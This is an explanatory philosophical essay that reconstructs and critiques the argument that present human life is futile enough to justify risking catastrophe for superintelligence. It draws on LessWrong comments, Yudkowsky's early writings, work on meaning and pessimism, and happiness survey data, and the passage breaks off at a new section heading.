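# Is human life futile without advanced technology, and would that justify accepting catastrophic risk?

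## The argument and the people who have made it

Supporters of the futility argument take a bleak view of human life as people now live it, hope that advanced technology could transform it, and conclude that humanity should accept a large risk of catastrophe to bring the change about. Catastrophe here means an event that kills all or most people now alive. Advanced technology means technology that would end ageing, most disease and much suffering. It might do so through medicine, changes to the brain, or superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

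The argument combines ideas from several older bodies of thought. Philosophical pessimism is the view that the bad in human life outweighs the good. Arthur Schopenhauer defended it in the nineteenth century, and David Benatar defends a version of it today. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least regrettable, to bring people into existence. Pessimists have an obvious reason to be antinatalists, but neither view entails the other. Someone might, for example, object to having children only because children cannot consent to being born. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Transhumanists need not think that life is bad now, since people who enjoy life have a reason to want more of it.

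No book or paper is the standard statement of the futility argument. Parts of it turn up in forum comments, in old mailing-list posts and in the accounts of its opponents, and the five steps that follow are a reconstruction from those parts:

1. Suffering, death and repetition dominate ordinary human life.
2. Ordinary human life is therefore futile.
3. So the world would lose little if it ended.
4. Advanced technology could make life far better.
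5. So humanity should accept a large risk of catastrophe to get that technology.

Steps 1 to 3 make the possible loss look small, and step 4 makes the possible gain look large. Anyone who reaches the conclusion through these steps is treating present human life like a free lottery ticket with a fortune as the prize, for which almost any odds are good enough.

Even if human life is futile, losing it may not be a small loss. A life can fail at some grand purpose and still be pleasant for the person living it, so ending it takes something from that person. The list also leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs, which is that the dangerous route to advanced technology is the only one, or is so much faster than the others that the time saved is worth the danger. Someone who thinks present life is worthless still has good reason to prefer a safe route to the same technology, if one exists.

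### Forum comments

The bluntest statement of the second step is a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, AI and the future. The commenter wrote that human life on Earth is, "from my point of view", "boring/pointless without the Singularity". The Singularity is the upheaval that would follow once technology produced minds greater than human ones. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he thought such minds were imminent and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

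The commenter gave no grounds for the remark, and the replies focused on that omission. One reader could not see how anyone would arrive at such values. This reader thought that merely doubling the human lifespan would be better than nothing, and that even a future much like the present would leave interesting things to find out, such as whether P = NP (a central question about the limits of efficient computation), whether the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, is true, and whether anything can travel faster than light. The same reader added that such remarks make transhumanists look religious, because some religions also teach that everything is meaningless without them.

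Another participant defended a weaker version of the remark, in which even the best futures without radical technology are orders of magnitude less appealing than futures with it. The participant said that denying those futures any value at all "seems a bit extreme", and that most people would take the original comment as expressing enthusiasm, with real life looking boring only by comparison.

A present-day life can be worth far less than a technologically transformed one without being worthless. Suppose a decent present-day life scores 10 on some scale and a transformed life scores 10,000. A person who dies in a catastrophe still loses the whole 10. The gap can support taking risks, because a small chance of 10,000 may be worth more than a certain 10, but someone can argue this without calling present life pointless.

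A different LessWrong writer professes both antinatalism and transhumanism, two camps that the philosopher Michael Hauskeller has argued share a diagnosis of the human condition. The writer says the antinatalism "definitely comes second", for practical reasons. Humanity will never collectively decide to stop having children, the writer argues, whereas only a disaster could prevent some sort of singularity, so working on the singularity is more worthwhile. The writer also imagines a world in which humanity adopts antinatalism but still engineers a friendly singularity before dying out, and another in which no singularity comes and the last people, free of "the burden of hope", find some peace. The writer considers both too improbable to affect what we should do in practice. The comment combines a dark view of life with great hope for technology, which covers the first and fourth steps of the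 argument. But the writer never recommends gambling with everyone's survival, and mentions disaster only as something that would stop the singularity.

These comments show that some people hold parts of the argument, but not how many. The essay *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong as "driven by the age-old quest to defeat death", but that doesn't show how many people hold the argument either. Even if the description is fair, hating death is at least as natural for people who love life as for people who find it futile.

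### Yudkowsky's early case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known opponents of a race to superintelligence. As a teenager he wanted to build it as soon as possible, and his posts from the time are the fullest record of anyone reasoning towards the fifth step. In *Sites*, a post from November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity", which offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" According to a comment on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications*, the earliest copy of the essay that one reader could find dates from after an update in 2000, so the mailing-list posts are safer evidence of what he thought in 1996.

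In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky explained that people justify most goals by pointing to further goals, and that the meaning of life would have to be a goal that justified itself. He could not work out what it was, so he proposed an interim goal of creating minds that could. He was in a hurry because he did not know the meaning of life, not because he believed life had none. He did accept that losing human lives would matter little if they were futile. If they turned out to lack objective meaning, he wrote, then "ethically speaking" he would not care whether the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, ground people up for spare atoms. But he immediately added that he believed human lives do have meaning.

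Yudkowsky did not think he was gambling either. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, an exchange in which he said he was more certain that the Powers would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day. His correspondent, Tim Freeman, agreed that the Singularity mattered above almost everything, but concluded that the aim should be to reach it with the highest possible probability, however long that took. Freeman thought the suffering in the meantime was small compared with the experience that everyone would lose if the Singularity never came. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because time was running out, and that if the Singularity had not arrived by 2035 it never would. Freeman's objection is also awkward for the futility argument, because the larger the share of all value a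 person places in the transformed future, the worse it is to lose that future by hurrying.

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from September 1998, comes nearest to making the whole argument. By then Yudkowsky (1998) had lost his confidence that ethical superintelligences would keep people alive. He said he was ready to accept that life might be meaningless and that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for the entire human race. He argued that this should change nothing. In his view, the death of the present generation is no special tragedy, because every earlier generation has died, and humanity is certain to die out within a billion years anyway. He asked whether it is "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater" and so gives meaning to all its dead ancestors. He also asked why the choice between Singularity and extinction should be put off, since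 some generation will have to face it. He reported that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. Those probabilities cover several questions at once, including whether life has meaning and whether people would be upgraded or killed, so he came close to endorsing a 90% chance of extinction but did not quite do so.

Even Yudkowsky's post lacks the first two steps of the futility argument. He did not say that suffering or repetition spoils human life, and he treated its meaninglessness as something he could face if it proved true. Where the futility argument appeals to misery, he appealed to the fact that everyone dies. The post also differs on who would benefit, since the "something greater" might be a successor to humanity, with no human beings left to enjoy it.

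Yudkowsky (1999) also described a happier prize in *Dreams of Transcendence*, where he hoped for freedom from pain, endless growth in mind and character for every human being, and life "without bound, without end". This is the strongest form of the fourth step. A puzzle he had set earlier that year, in *Singularity Mind-Benders*, exposes a tension between such hopes and the claim of futility. Yudkowsky (1999) reasoned that if mortal life is totally meaningless, it would be logical for a superintelligence to exterminate mortals for their atoms, and mortals who knew this would refuse to build one. Anyone who calls present life worthless but hopes to be rescued by a wise machine therefore has to explain why the machine would disagree.

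By the end of the 1990s, Yudkowsky was arguing that AI should be built quickly so that humanity would survive. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and said that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. He thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the most likely cause of human extinction, and he wanted a self-improving AI to arrive before it, by 2010 or preferably by 2005. He would have had no reason to draw up this plan if he had thought little would be lost in a catastrophe.

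Yudkowsky later went back over this period and rejected most of it. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls noticing in 1997 or 1998 that the survival of intelligent life was at stake, and then deciding to go "full steam ahead on AI", which was what he had meant to do already. The reason was new and the plan was the same, and he now regards that as a symptom of bad thinking. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs his argument of 1997, with a warning that he does not trust his memory of the details. It can be put in a line of algebra. Let m be the probability that life has meaning, and V the expected value of some action if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth 0. The expected value of the action is then

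m × V + (1 − m) × 0 = m × V.

As long as m, the probability that life has a meaning, is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action comes out best. The young Yudkowsky concluded that he could ignore the possibility of meaninglessness, act as though life had a meaning, and build a superintelligence to discover what it was. The older Yudkowsky objects that the argument doesn't depend on giving every outcome a value of zero if life is meaningless. If every outcome were given 100 instead, the term would still drop out, because all outcomes would still be equally good. His younger self had treated value as a substance that outcomes contain, but a utility scale records only preferences among them.

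This argument is easy to confuse with the futility argument, since both begin from the thought that life may be worth nothing. In the 1997 reasoning, that means everything is worth nothing, including the transformed future, so the possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The futility argument applies the thought only to present life and treats the future as worth a great deal, and this difference in value is supposed to justify the risk. Yudkowsky has since written on his website that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

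### A version that grants that life is good

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page he wrote with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky says that he spent several years as an accelerationist, hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that "AI alignment didn't come free". Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the aims that people want it to pursue. The two also describe people who still favour taking the risk. Most of these people argue that ageing and disease kill people every day and that superintelligence could bring cures much sooner, so more people will die if it is delayed. A few, they report, admit in private that they want immortality for themselves and would risk every adult and child on the planet for a small chance of it. Yudkowsky and Soares name nobody and are hostile to the position, so their account is weak evidence about who holds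 it or why. But neither motive involves contempt for ordinary life, and people who want to save the dying presumably think those lives are worth saving.

The argument has a strong version and a moderate one. In the strong version, present life is worth almost nothing, so a catastrophe would destroy almost nothing. In the moderate version, present life is good but ends in death, so a dangerous cure may be worth the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the moderate version most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He gives present life a positive value and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

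The moderate version needs none of the first three steps. Suppose a woman enjoys nearly every day of her life but has a heart condition that will kill her within a year. She may well agree to an operation that carries a serious chance of killing her at once. Her decision doesn't imply that her days are miserable or repetitive, or that little would be lost if she died in surgery. She agrees because she will soon lose those days anyway and would like many more of them. If the years after the operation would be about as good as the years before it, she can compare the expected number of years with and without surgery, without deciding how good a year is. For her, death only limits how much time she has left, whereas in the first step of the futility argument it counts against the worth of living.

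Different facts would therefore refute the two versions. Proof that most people find their lives well worth living would refute the strong version but not the moderate one. It might even support the moderate version, since good lives are the ones most worth prolonging. The moderate version fails if advanced technology would add few years to anyone's life, or if people could gain the same years at less risk.

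Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that second point. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy because humanity can take the time to build superintelligence properly. In the meantime, they say, sick people can turn to ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools that speed it up, and brain preservation, which would keep people's brains intact until medicine could revive them. They answer the objection that people will die during the delay by saying that a rushed superintelligence would kill the same people. That answer is decisive only if a rushed superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, as they believe. Somebody who gives it an even chance of going well has to count the people who would die while waiting, and brain preservation depends on medicine that does not yet exist.

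## What it means to call a life futile

The LessWrong commenter who called human life pointless without the Singularity did not say what aim life fails to achieve, so nobody can tell whether the remark is true. Bailing out a leaking boat is futile if the aim is to keep it afloat forever, but it may work if the aim is to stay afloat until a lifeboat arrives.

In *Futility and the Meaning of Life Debate* (2002), Brooke Alan Trisel takes a definition of futility from medicine, where doctors have argued over when to stop treating a patient. The physician Lawrence Schneiderman proposed two tests. By the quantitative test, a treatment is futile if doctors conclude that it was useless in the last 100 cases. By the qualitative test, it is futile if it only keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive, or if the patient will always depend on intensive care. Trisel concludes that futility in both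 tests means repeated failure to bring about an intended result.

Whether something is judged futile therefore depends on its aim. Trisel imagines a patient who has been in a vegetative state for nine months after a head injury. The doctor wants the patient to wake, recover some physical functioning and eventually leave intensive care, and judges further treatment futile. The family wants only for the patient to wake, and because there is a remote chance of that, they judge that treatment is not futile. They accept the doctor's prognosis but disagree about the aim of treatment. Trisel concludes that the more people expect of an activity, the more likely they are to call it futile.

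Trisel suggests that asking whether life is futile is like asking whether it is effective, and the natural response is "effective at what?" If a god had created human beings to rescue a dying alien civilisation, and they kept failing, that god might reasonably call human life futile. Trisel doesn't believe that anyone created human life for a purpose. If no one did, life has no purpose to fail at, so it could be futile only relative to the aims people set.

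### Which aim?

Supporters of the futility argument need to identify an aim that ordinary life fails to achieve but a technologically transformed life would achieve. If both lives fail, the technology would not solve the problem. The three most common aims are lasting forever, mattering to the universe, and being happy.

Everyone now alive will fail to live for ever, but so would people who never aged, since they could still die in accidents and would be unlikely to outlive the stars. Someone who thinks life is futile without advanced technology could choose a lesser aim, perhaps living a thousand years, which ordinary people can't do and transformed people might. But a person who lives for eighty years has partly achieved that aim. It is also doubtful that people aim at endless life in most of what they do, such as cooking dinner. Trisel quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier, who thought that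 all our actions would be futile only if every one of them aimed at living for ever.

People transformed by advanced technology would find it no easier to matter to the universe. Trisel imagines a space station stretching across the galaxy. It too would be dust one day, so anyone who dismisses human life for that reason has to dismiss the station as well. Trisel suspects that people who want to matter to the universe would raise their standard as soon as they met it, and that if a superior being assured them that life was significant, they would want "a second opinion".

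Happiness suits the argument much better, because most people want it, some never get much of it, and technology that ended most disease might well give them more. But people differ in how happy they are, so the claim that human life fails at happiness depends on how many people fail and how badly, and evidence could show it to be false.

### Well-being and meaning

An activity can be futile and still worthwhile. In another of Trisel's examples, one runner has crossed the finishing line and the others are still on the track. For those whose only aim was to win, running on is now futile. Most of them finish anyway, because they enjoy running, take pride in not giving up, or would be ashamed to stop. Running on is futile for them because it can no longer bring them the win, but they decide whether it is worthwhile by weighing all its benefits against all its drawbacks. A person can also succeed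 at everything they attempt and still be miserable.

Meaning in life, the worth or point of a life, is different from success and pleasure. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that people find it by loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them actively. On her account, the love, the worthiness and the active engagement are all necessary. An assembly-line worker may know that the work is valuable but feel nothing for it. Someone who smokes pot or does crosswords all day may love doing so, but Wolf thinks the activity isn't worth that devotion. A person who only admires something valuable from a distance isn't actively engaged with it.

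The parts also have to connect. Wolf imagines that the pot smoker's fumes drift next door and ease the pain of a neighbour with AIDS. The smoker now does some good by doing something they love, but Wolf doesn't think this makes their life more meaningful if they don't care about the neighbour.

A life that is meaningful in this way may not be comfortable. Wolf distinguishes fulfilment from ordinary pleasure, noting that a roller coaster ride or a hot fudge sundae gives plenty of pleasure without being fulfilling. Writing a book or caring for a sick friend can be fulfilling even though both bring stress, disappointment and sometimes pain.

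The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that meaning and happiness are separate concepts, a view he defends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026). One of his examples is Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, which would feed its user pleasant experiences. A life spent inside it could be very happy, but few people would call it meaningful. Van Gogh's paintings won their admirers after he died. It seems natural to say that this gave his life more meaning, but odd to say that it made him better off. People can also gain meaning by giving up their own good for others, as Mother Teresa did in the popular picture of her.

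Metz is making a point about concepts, and he allows that someone might still argue that unhappy lives are meaningless. They would need an argument because neither "unhappy" nor "meaningless" implies the other. He also notes that a minority of philosophers reduce meaning to objective well-being, which is whatever is good for a person whether or not it feels good. Even if they are right, counting pleasant and unpleasant hours would not show how much meaning a life has.

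Meaning and futility are partly linked. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* adopts a later definition of Wolf's, which requires a person to be "at least somewhat successfully" engaged in something of value. By that definition, someone who failed completely at every worthwhile thing they tried would have a meaningless life. Partial success is enough, so a campaigner who wins a few small reforms but never the large one can still have led a very meaningful life.

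### Nagel on absurdity

People who call life futile often call it absurd as well, and often for the same reasons. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, thinks life is absurd but that the usual reasons for saying so are bad ones. He begins with the remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. His reply goes as follows:

1. Suppose that nothing people do today will matter in a million years.
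2. Then, by the same reasoning, nothing about the world in a million years matters today.
3. One fact about the world in a million years is that today's actions won't matter then.
4. So that fact doesn't matter today.

The second line doesn't follow from the first by logic alone. Someone could claim that events lose importance as they move further into the past, while facts about the distant future matter now. But they would have to explain why so long a gap destroys importance in only one direction.

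Nagel has another reply that doesn't rely on symmetry. If our actions mattering today doesn't stop life being absurd, it is hard to see how their mattering in a million years would. Perhaps the idea is that whatever truly matters will always matter. But then nobody can know that a person's present misery won't matter in a million years without already knowing that it doesn't matter at all, which is what the remark was supposed to prove.

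He makes a similar argument about the length of our lives and our size. If a life of seventy years is absurd, he asks, wouldn't an eternal one be infinitely absurd? Nor is it clear why filling the universe would make us less absurd.

Another familiar complaint is that people work to earn money to feed themselves so that they can keep working, until they die and the sequence has led nowhere. Nagel answers that chains of reasons end within life all the time. Taking an aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove is reasonable without any further purpose. If every reason needed another behind it, the demand would never end, and even eternal life couldn't satisfy it.

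In Nagel's own account, a situation is absurd when there is a conspicuous gap between what somebody aspires to and what is happening, as when a man's trousers fall down while he is being knighted. He thinks human life as a whole is absurd because two unavoidable points of view clash. People can't live without taking their lives seriously, but they can also step back and see that everything they take seriously is open to doubt. They can't answer the doubt, yet they carry on almost exactly as before. A mouse also works hard to stay alive, but its life isn't absurd, because it can't step back and see that it is only a mouse.

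Nagel argues that joining a larger cause doesn't help, because people can step back from human history, science or the glory of God in the same way. But he doesn't find this very distressing. He argues that the ability to step back is one of our most advanced traits, and that we should respond with irony rather than despair.

David Velleman objects in *Life Absurd?* that Nagel has described something other than absurdity. Losing one's trousers in front of the Queen is ridiculous, he writes, whereas the idiot's tale to which Macbeth compares life is absurd because it signifies nothing. If Velleman is right, people who call life absurd are complaining that it makes no sense, and Nagel's talk of irony doesn't answer that complaint.

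A life can be absurd in Nagel's sense without being futile. In his example, a man's trousers fall down as he is being knighted, but he still receives the knighthood. Advanced technology would not remove this kind of absurdity. People who lived for thousands of years would have even more time to step back from their lives and question what they take seriously.

### Worth starting and worth continuing

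Step 3 of the futility argument, that little would be lost if the world ended, would look much more plausible if people's lives were not worth living. But "worth living" can mean two things. A life is worth starting if there was reason to create the person who lives it, and worth continuing if that person has reason to go on living. David Benatar, a pessimist and antinatalist, thinks that no life is worth starting but that some are worth continuing. Similarly, a family that would never have booked a holiday if they had known it would rain might still have good reason to stay for the second week.

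Benatar's explanation is that nobody misses anything by never existing. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he argues that the absence of pain is good even if no one is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. People who already exist, however, have interests, and death can deprive them. A life therefore has to be worse to make death preferable than to make never being born preferable.

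He applies this to the living in *No life is good*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He writes that our lives may be bad without being bad enough to justify suicide, which also hurts the bereaved. He rejects killing people against their wishes, partly because each person should decide, where possible, whether their own life has become unbearable. He concludes instead that people should stop having children. Benatar accepts something very like step 1, that suffering, death and repetition dominate ordinary life, but even he doesn't treat the deaths of living people as trivial.

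Metz would replace Benatar's two thresholds with one, proposing that starting a life is permissible if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this only restates what needs explaining, which is why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. In *To Be or Never to Have Been* (2013), Aaron Smuts argues against Benatar that a life rich in objective goods and low in objective bads is a net benefit to the person who gets it.

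Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, argues that if life is as bad as Benatar describes, death is good for most people. Leak compares the value of the rest of someone's life with the value of being dead, which is zero. Thinking well of one's life does make it somewhat better, so if the rest of a life would be worth −20 on the facts alone but the person's cheerful opinion of it adds 30, it is worth 10 and death would be a loss. Leak doubts that the rest of life would be worth more than zero for many people if Benatar's bleak picture were accurate, but does not try to establish that it is.

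Leak's conclusion would give supporters of the futility argument much of what they need for step 3. To establish it, they would have to show that most people's remaining years are worth less than nothing. Showing that those people should never have been born would not be enough, because a catastrophe would kill people who are already alive.

### Three lives

All the patients a doctor treats over forty years in a hospital will eventually die. Her career was futile if she set out to abolish death, but if she set out to relieve pain and give people more time, she succeeded thousands of times. If she cures a five-year-old of meningitis and the child lives to eighty, that eventual death doesn't make the cure a failure.

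Tolstoy would have disagreed. Metz attributes to him the argument that nothing is worth doing unless it makes a permanent difference to the world. Critics answer that preventing suffering is obviously worth the effort, even though everyone involved is mortal. Some go further and say that preventing suffering is worth a sacrifice only because people are mortal, since immortals could always be compensated later. The doctor may have spent much of her life exhausted, but whether she was happy is a separate question from whether her life had meaning. If she cared about her patients, it had plenty of meaning by Wolf's account.

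The next life is that of a woman Wolf imagines, whose world revolves around her pet goldfish. If she is content and the fish thrives, her well-being is high, and her life isn't futile because she achieves her aim every day. Wolf would find little meaning in her life, but philosophers who think meaning depends on what a person cares about would find more.

Real cases are harder to judge than the goldfish example. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt answered Wolf by describing a student of his who loved riding horses, studying their history and making friends with other horse lovers. According to the Blog of the APA's *What Makes a Life Meaningful?* (2018), he thought she had found meaning even though her passion did nothing for anyone else. Whoever is right, death would deprive both women of years they would have enjoyed.

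The last case is a chemist with severe arthritis who spends thirty years in pain and develops a drug that spares other people the same disease. She has succeeded at something difficult and important, so her life is neither futile nor short of meaning, but her well-being may have been very low. If only pleasure and pain count, it might have been better for her not to go on. If achievement is also good for the person who achieves it, or if caring about unfinished work gives her a reason to live, her life may have been well worth continuing. Of the three cases, hers best supports a pessimist, because nothing she achieved took away her pain. But a pessimist who cites her is appealing to her suffering, and would have to give up the claim that her life was futile.

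### From futility to a small loss

If the standard is lasting for ever, the same three people all fail equally. But they would not lose equally by dying tomorrow. The goldfish keeper might lose thirty contented years, while the chemist might lose a few years of mostly pain. So failing to last for ever can't be what determines how much each of them would lose.

The move from step 2, that ordinary human life is futile, to step 3 fails here. To repair it, supporters would have to add that nothing in a life is worth having unless it serves the aim at which the life fails. Nagel's aspirin is a counterexample, because relief from a headache is worth having whether or not it serves anything else. So are a friend's company and a good lunch. A woman who once hoped to be remembered in a million years, and now accepts that she won't be, still has such things and would lose them in a catastrophe.

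Trisel reaches a similar conclusion about whether to go on living. Anyone who has weighed everything good and bad in a life has already counted its failures, so calling it futile adds nothing. The common complaint that death makes life futile even counts against step 3, because people who mind that their lives will end usually want to live longer. Trisel quotes Baier, who wrote that the fact that life must end "does not show that it is not worth having while it lasts".

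### Aims that nobody can give up

Trisel advises people who find their striving futile to choose realistic goals. A pessimist can reasonably reply that some aims may not be optional. A runner who can't win can try for a personal best, because winning was optional. But if people can't help having an aim, or would be wrong to abandon it, then failing at it is a real misfortune and can't be blamed on excessive expectations.

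Rivka Weinberg (2021), in *Ultimate Meaning*, defends an aim of this sort. She argues that people are agents, and it makes sense for agents to want what they do to have a point. The point of an activity is a valued end outside it. Since a person's life contains all of that person's ends, the whole life has no end outside it. She concludes that leading a life is pointless and that people should be very sad about it. *Life Is Absurd and That Is Not OK* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that she and Nagel agree about much of the situation but differ over whether to respond with sadness or irony.

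Weinberg has a reason for wanting more than Nagel offers, since people plan their lives as wholes and may reasonably ask what the whole is for. But her argument doesn't support gambling on technology, because a life of ten thousand years would also contain all its own ends and would be just as pointless as a life of eighty. Her conclusion also applies only to a life as a whole, so a person may be sad that their life has no point and still have excellent reasons to do things within it, such as visiting a friend.

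Other philosophers say that human beings by nature deeply crave to go on realising their potential for ever. Metz replies that this craving is common among people raised in the Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions but much rarer among those raised in Confucian, Hindu or traditional African ones. If so, not all human beings are bound to want this.

The pessimist has a stronger argument about the wish to be free of severe suffering. Nobody chose that aim, and telling a person with cluster headaches to adopt more realistic goals would be cruel and useless. Technology might also achieve it, though it could not give a person's whole life a point. But failing at an unavoidable aim does not cancel everything else. Someone who has a terrible headache every month fails at this aim every month but still has the days in between. Step 3 would follow only if suffering took up so much of most people's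 lives, or were so bad while it lasted, that the rest could not make up for it.

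## Whether suffering outweighs the good in ordinary lives

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that suffering must outweigh the good because of how desire works. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argues that people want things because they lack them, and that they experience the lack as pain. In his view, satisfaction is only relief from this pain, and it soon fades. Then either another desire starts to hurt or boredom sets in, which he also counted as suffering, so he compared life to a pendulum swinging between pain and boredom.

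Part of his evidence is that we notice pain but not its absence. A man whose shoe pinches notices the shoe and ignores the health of the rest of his body.

Supporters of the futility argument should be wary of this theory. If satisfaction leads only to boredom, technology that satisfied more desires more quickly would leave people bored sooner. It would help them only if it changed how they desire things.

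Schopenhauer's theory fits some desires well. Many smokers smoke mainly to stop the craving. But a hungry person on the way to dinner with friends may enjoy having an appetite, and a reader halfway through a detective story wants to know who did it but would be annoyed to be told. Some pleasures don't follow a lack. Plato's example was a pleasant smell, which can delight someone who wasn't missing it. Schopenhauer could insist that these people had a craving they hadn't noticed, but he would then be inferring the craving from the pleasure, and no experience could count against his theory.

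### Benatar on pain and pleasure

David Benatar's argument about the quality of life rests on comparisons between the good and bad things that happen to people, and it doesn't need a theory of desire. He makes it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), *The Human Predicament* (2017) and the essay *No life is good*.

Benatar argues that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, and he asks doubters whether they would accept an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of the most delightful pleasure. Pain can also last longer. Chronic pain is common, but he thinks there is no such thing as chronic pleasure. A bad back can last for decades, while a good meal lasts a few hours. Some people are contented for years, but he doesn't count contentment as chronic pleasure. Harm also comes faster than recovery. A driver can break her spine in a second, and no good luck could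 restore her as quickly.

Healthy people suffer too, in smaller ways. Benatar lists hunger, thirst, a full bladder, tiredness, and being too hot or too cold, all of which return day after day.

If life is as bad as Benatar claims, most people misjudge their own lives. He attributes this to three psychological tendencies. People remember good things more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They adapt to misfortune and stop taking it into account. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook the hardships that everyone shares. He thinks evolution would favour these tendencies, since people who saw how bad life was would presumably have fewer children.

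The torture example is persuasive about extremes, but most years of most lives contain no torture. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours in a year. Suppose each ordinary hour is mildly good and scores 1, and an hour of agony scores −1,000. A year with one hour of agony then totals 4,839, and a year with ten totals −4,170. Even if agony is far more intense than pleasure, whether ordinary lives are good on balance also depends on how often agony happens and to how many people.

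### Why the asymmetry is a different argument

Benatar is better known for arguing that no life is worth starting because of an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. This argument doesn't depend on how good or bad lives are. If it is good to avoid pain by never existing, and not bad to miss pleasure that way, then even a life of bliss spoiled by a single pinprick would be worse than never existing.

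The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected in a 2009 review that Benatar switches between two kinds of value, calling missing pain good from an impersonal point of view but missing pleasure "not bad" because it isn't bad *for* anyone. She argued that the asymmetry would disappear if he judged both in the same way. Benatar answers that he judges both by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed.

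Neither side of this dispute supports the futility argument. The asymmetry gives parents a reason not to have children, but it gives nobody a reason to endanger people who already exist. Someone already living a life of bliss with one pinprick has an enormous amount to lose.

### What his critics say about quality

In *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (2021), the philosopher Iddo Landau accepts for the sake of argument that bad things weigh more than good ones, but points out that a life with a lot of good and only a little bad would still be good overall. If each unit of bad counts three times as much as a unit of good, a life with ten units of good and two of bad has a net value of plus four.

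The bioethicist David DeGrazia argued in 2010 that Benatar distorts what the main theories of well-being imply. One of them is hedonism, according to which how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant it is. To a hedonist, a full bladder is bad only insofar as it feels bad, so a woman who is so absorbed in a film that she barely notices hers is hardly worse off, even though Benatar could add it to his list of daily discomforts.

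Even some antinatalists reject the argument. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, call Benatar's argument from the poor quality of all lives "unconvincing" and his asymmetry "incomprehensible", though they discuss them only briefly and don't refute them. They object to having children because, they argue, parenthood gives people's lives meaning only when others have manipulated them into thinking so before they can form their own ideas of happiness.

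Benatar argues that even if we need bad experiences to appreciate good ones, life would be better if we didn't. When people object that they are happy, he replies that the psychological research gives us reason to doubt their testimony.

His best answer to arithmetic like Landau's is that the quality of a life depends on more than its good minus its bad. The order in which things happen matters, and some suffering may be so terrible that no amount of good could make up for it. That may well be true of years of torture. But the first step of the futility argument requires suffering of that kind in most ordinary lives, and philosophers can't discover by reflection whether it is there.

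### Asking people about their whole lives

The largest body of evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, which surveys more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries and territories in a typical year, according to the World Happiness Report. Interviewers ask people where they stand on an imaginary ladder that runs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of that annual report, gives the latest national averages, for 2023 to 2025. Finland ranks highest at 7.764. The United States averages 6.816, China 6.074 and India 4.536. Afghanistan ranks lowest at 1.446, and Afghan women average 1.26. Of the 147 countries ranked, 46 average below 5.

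The ladder question asks people to rate their lives between the worst and the best they can imagine, so 5 doesn't necessarily mark the line between good and bad lives. The worst life a person can imagine may be very bad, and someone who chooses 4 is saying that their life is a little closer to that than to the best. They may still be glad to be alive. The ladder is useful for comparing groups of people and tracking changes over time, but it can't by itself show whether anyone's life is good on balance.

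To judge whether suffering outweighs the good in ordinary lives, researchers need to know the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82.

Much of that range comes from the wording of the questions. When researchers asked 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life becomes worse than dying, the average answer was 0.56. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* describes the institute's own British survey, in which people said they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at about 1.3, but neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3. The highest estimate, 6.05, came from asking what level would be minimally acceptable for living an extra year.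 Two of the eight estimates are above 5, and the other six average 1.87.

The questions about death are the most relevant to the futility argument, because that argument is about lives already under way. A person can be dissatisfied with life and still have good reason to go on living. But most of these surveys were small. Only one research team, which questioned 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain, had more than 130 respondents to any question.

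Theory doesn't settle the matter either. The Happier Lives Institute points out that a neutral point of 5 would imply that extending the lives of very many people is bad for them. A neutral point of 0 would imply that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale goes no lower. The institute suggests that different measures may have different neutral points. On a scale of happiness, 5 might mean neither happy nor unhappy, which a hedonist could reasonably treat as neutral. On a scale of life satisfaction, it may be up to each person to decide where their life stops being worth continuing.

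The choice of neutral point makes a large difference. If someone lives another 30 years at 7 out of 10, those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units with a neutral point of 5, but the same years are worth 150 units with a neutral point of 2.

### Asking how people feel

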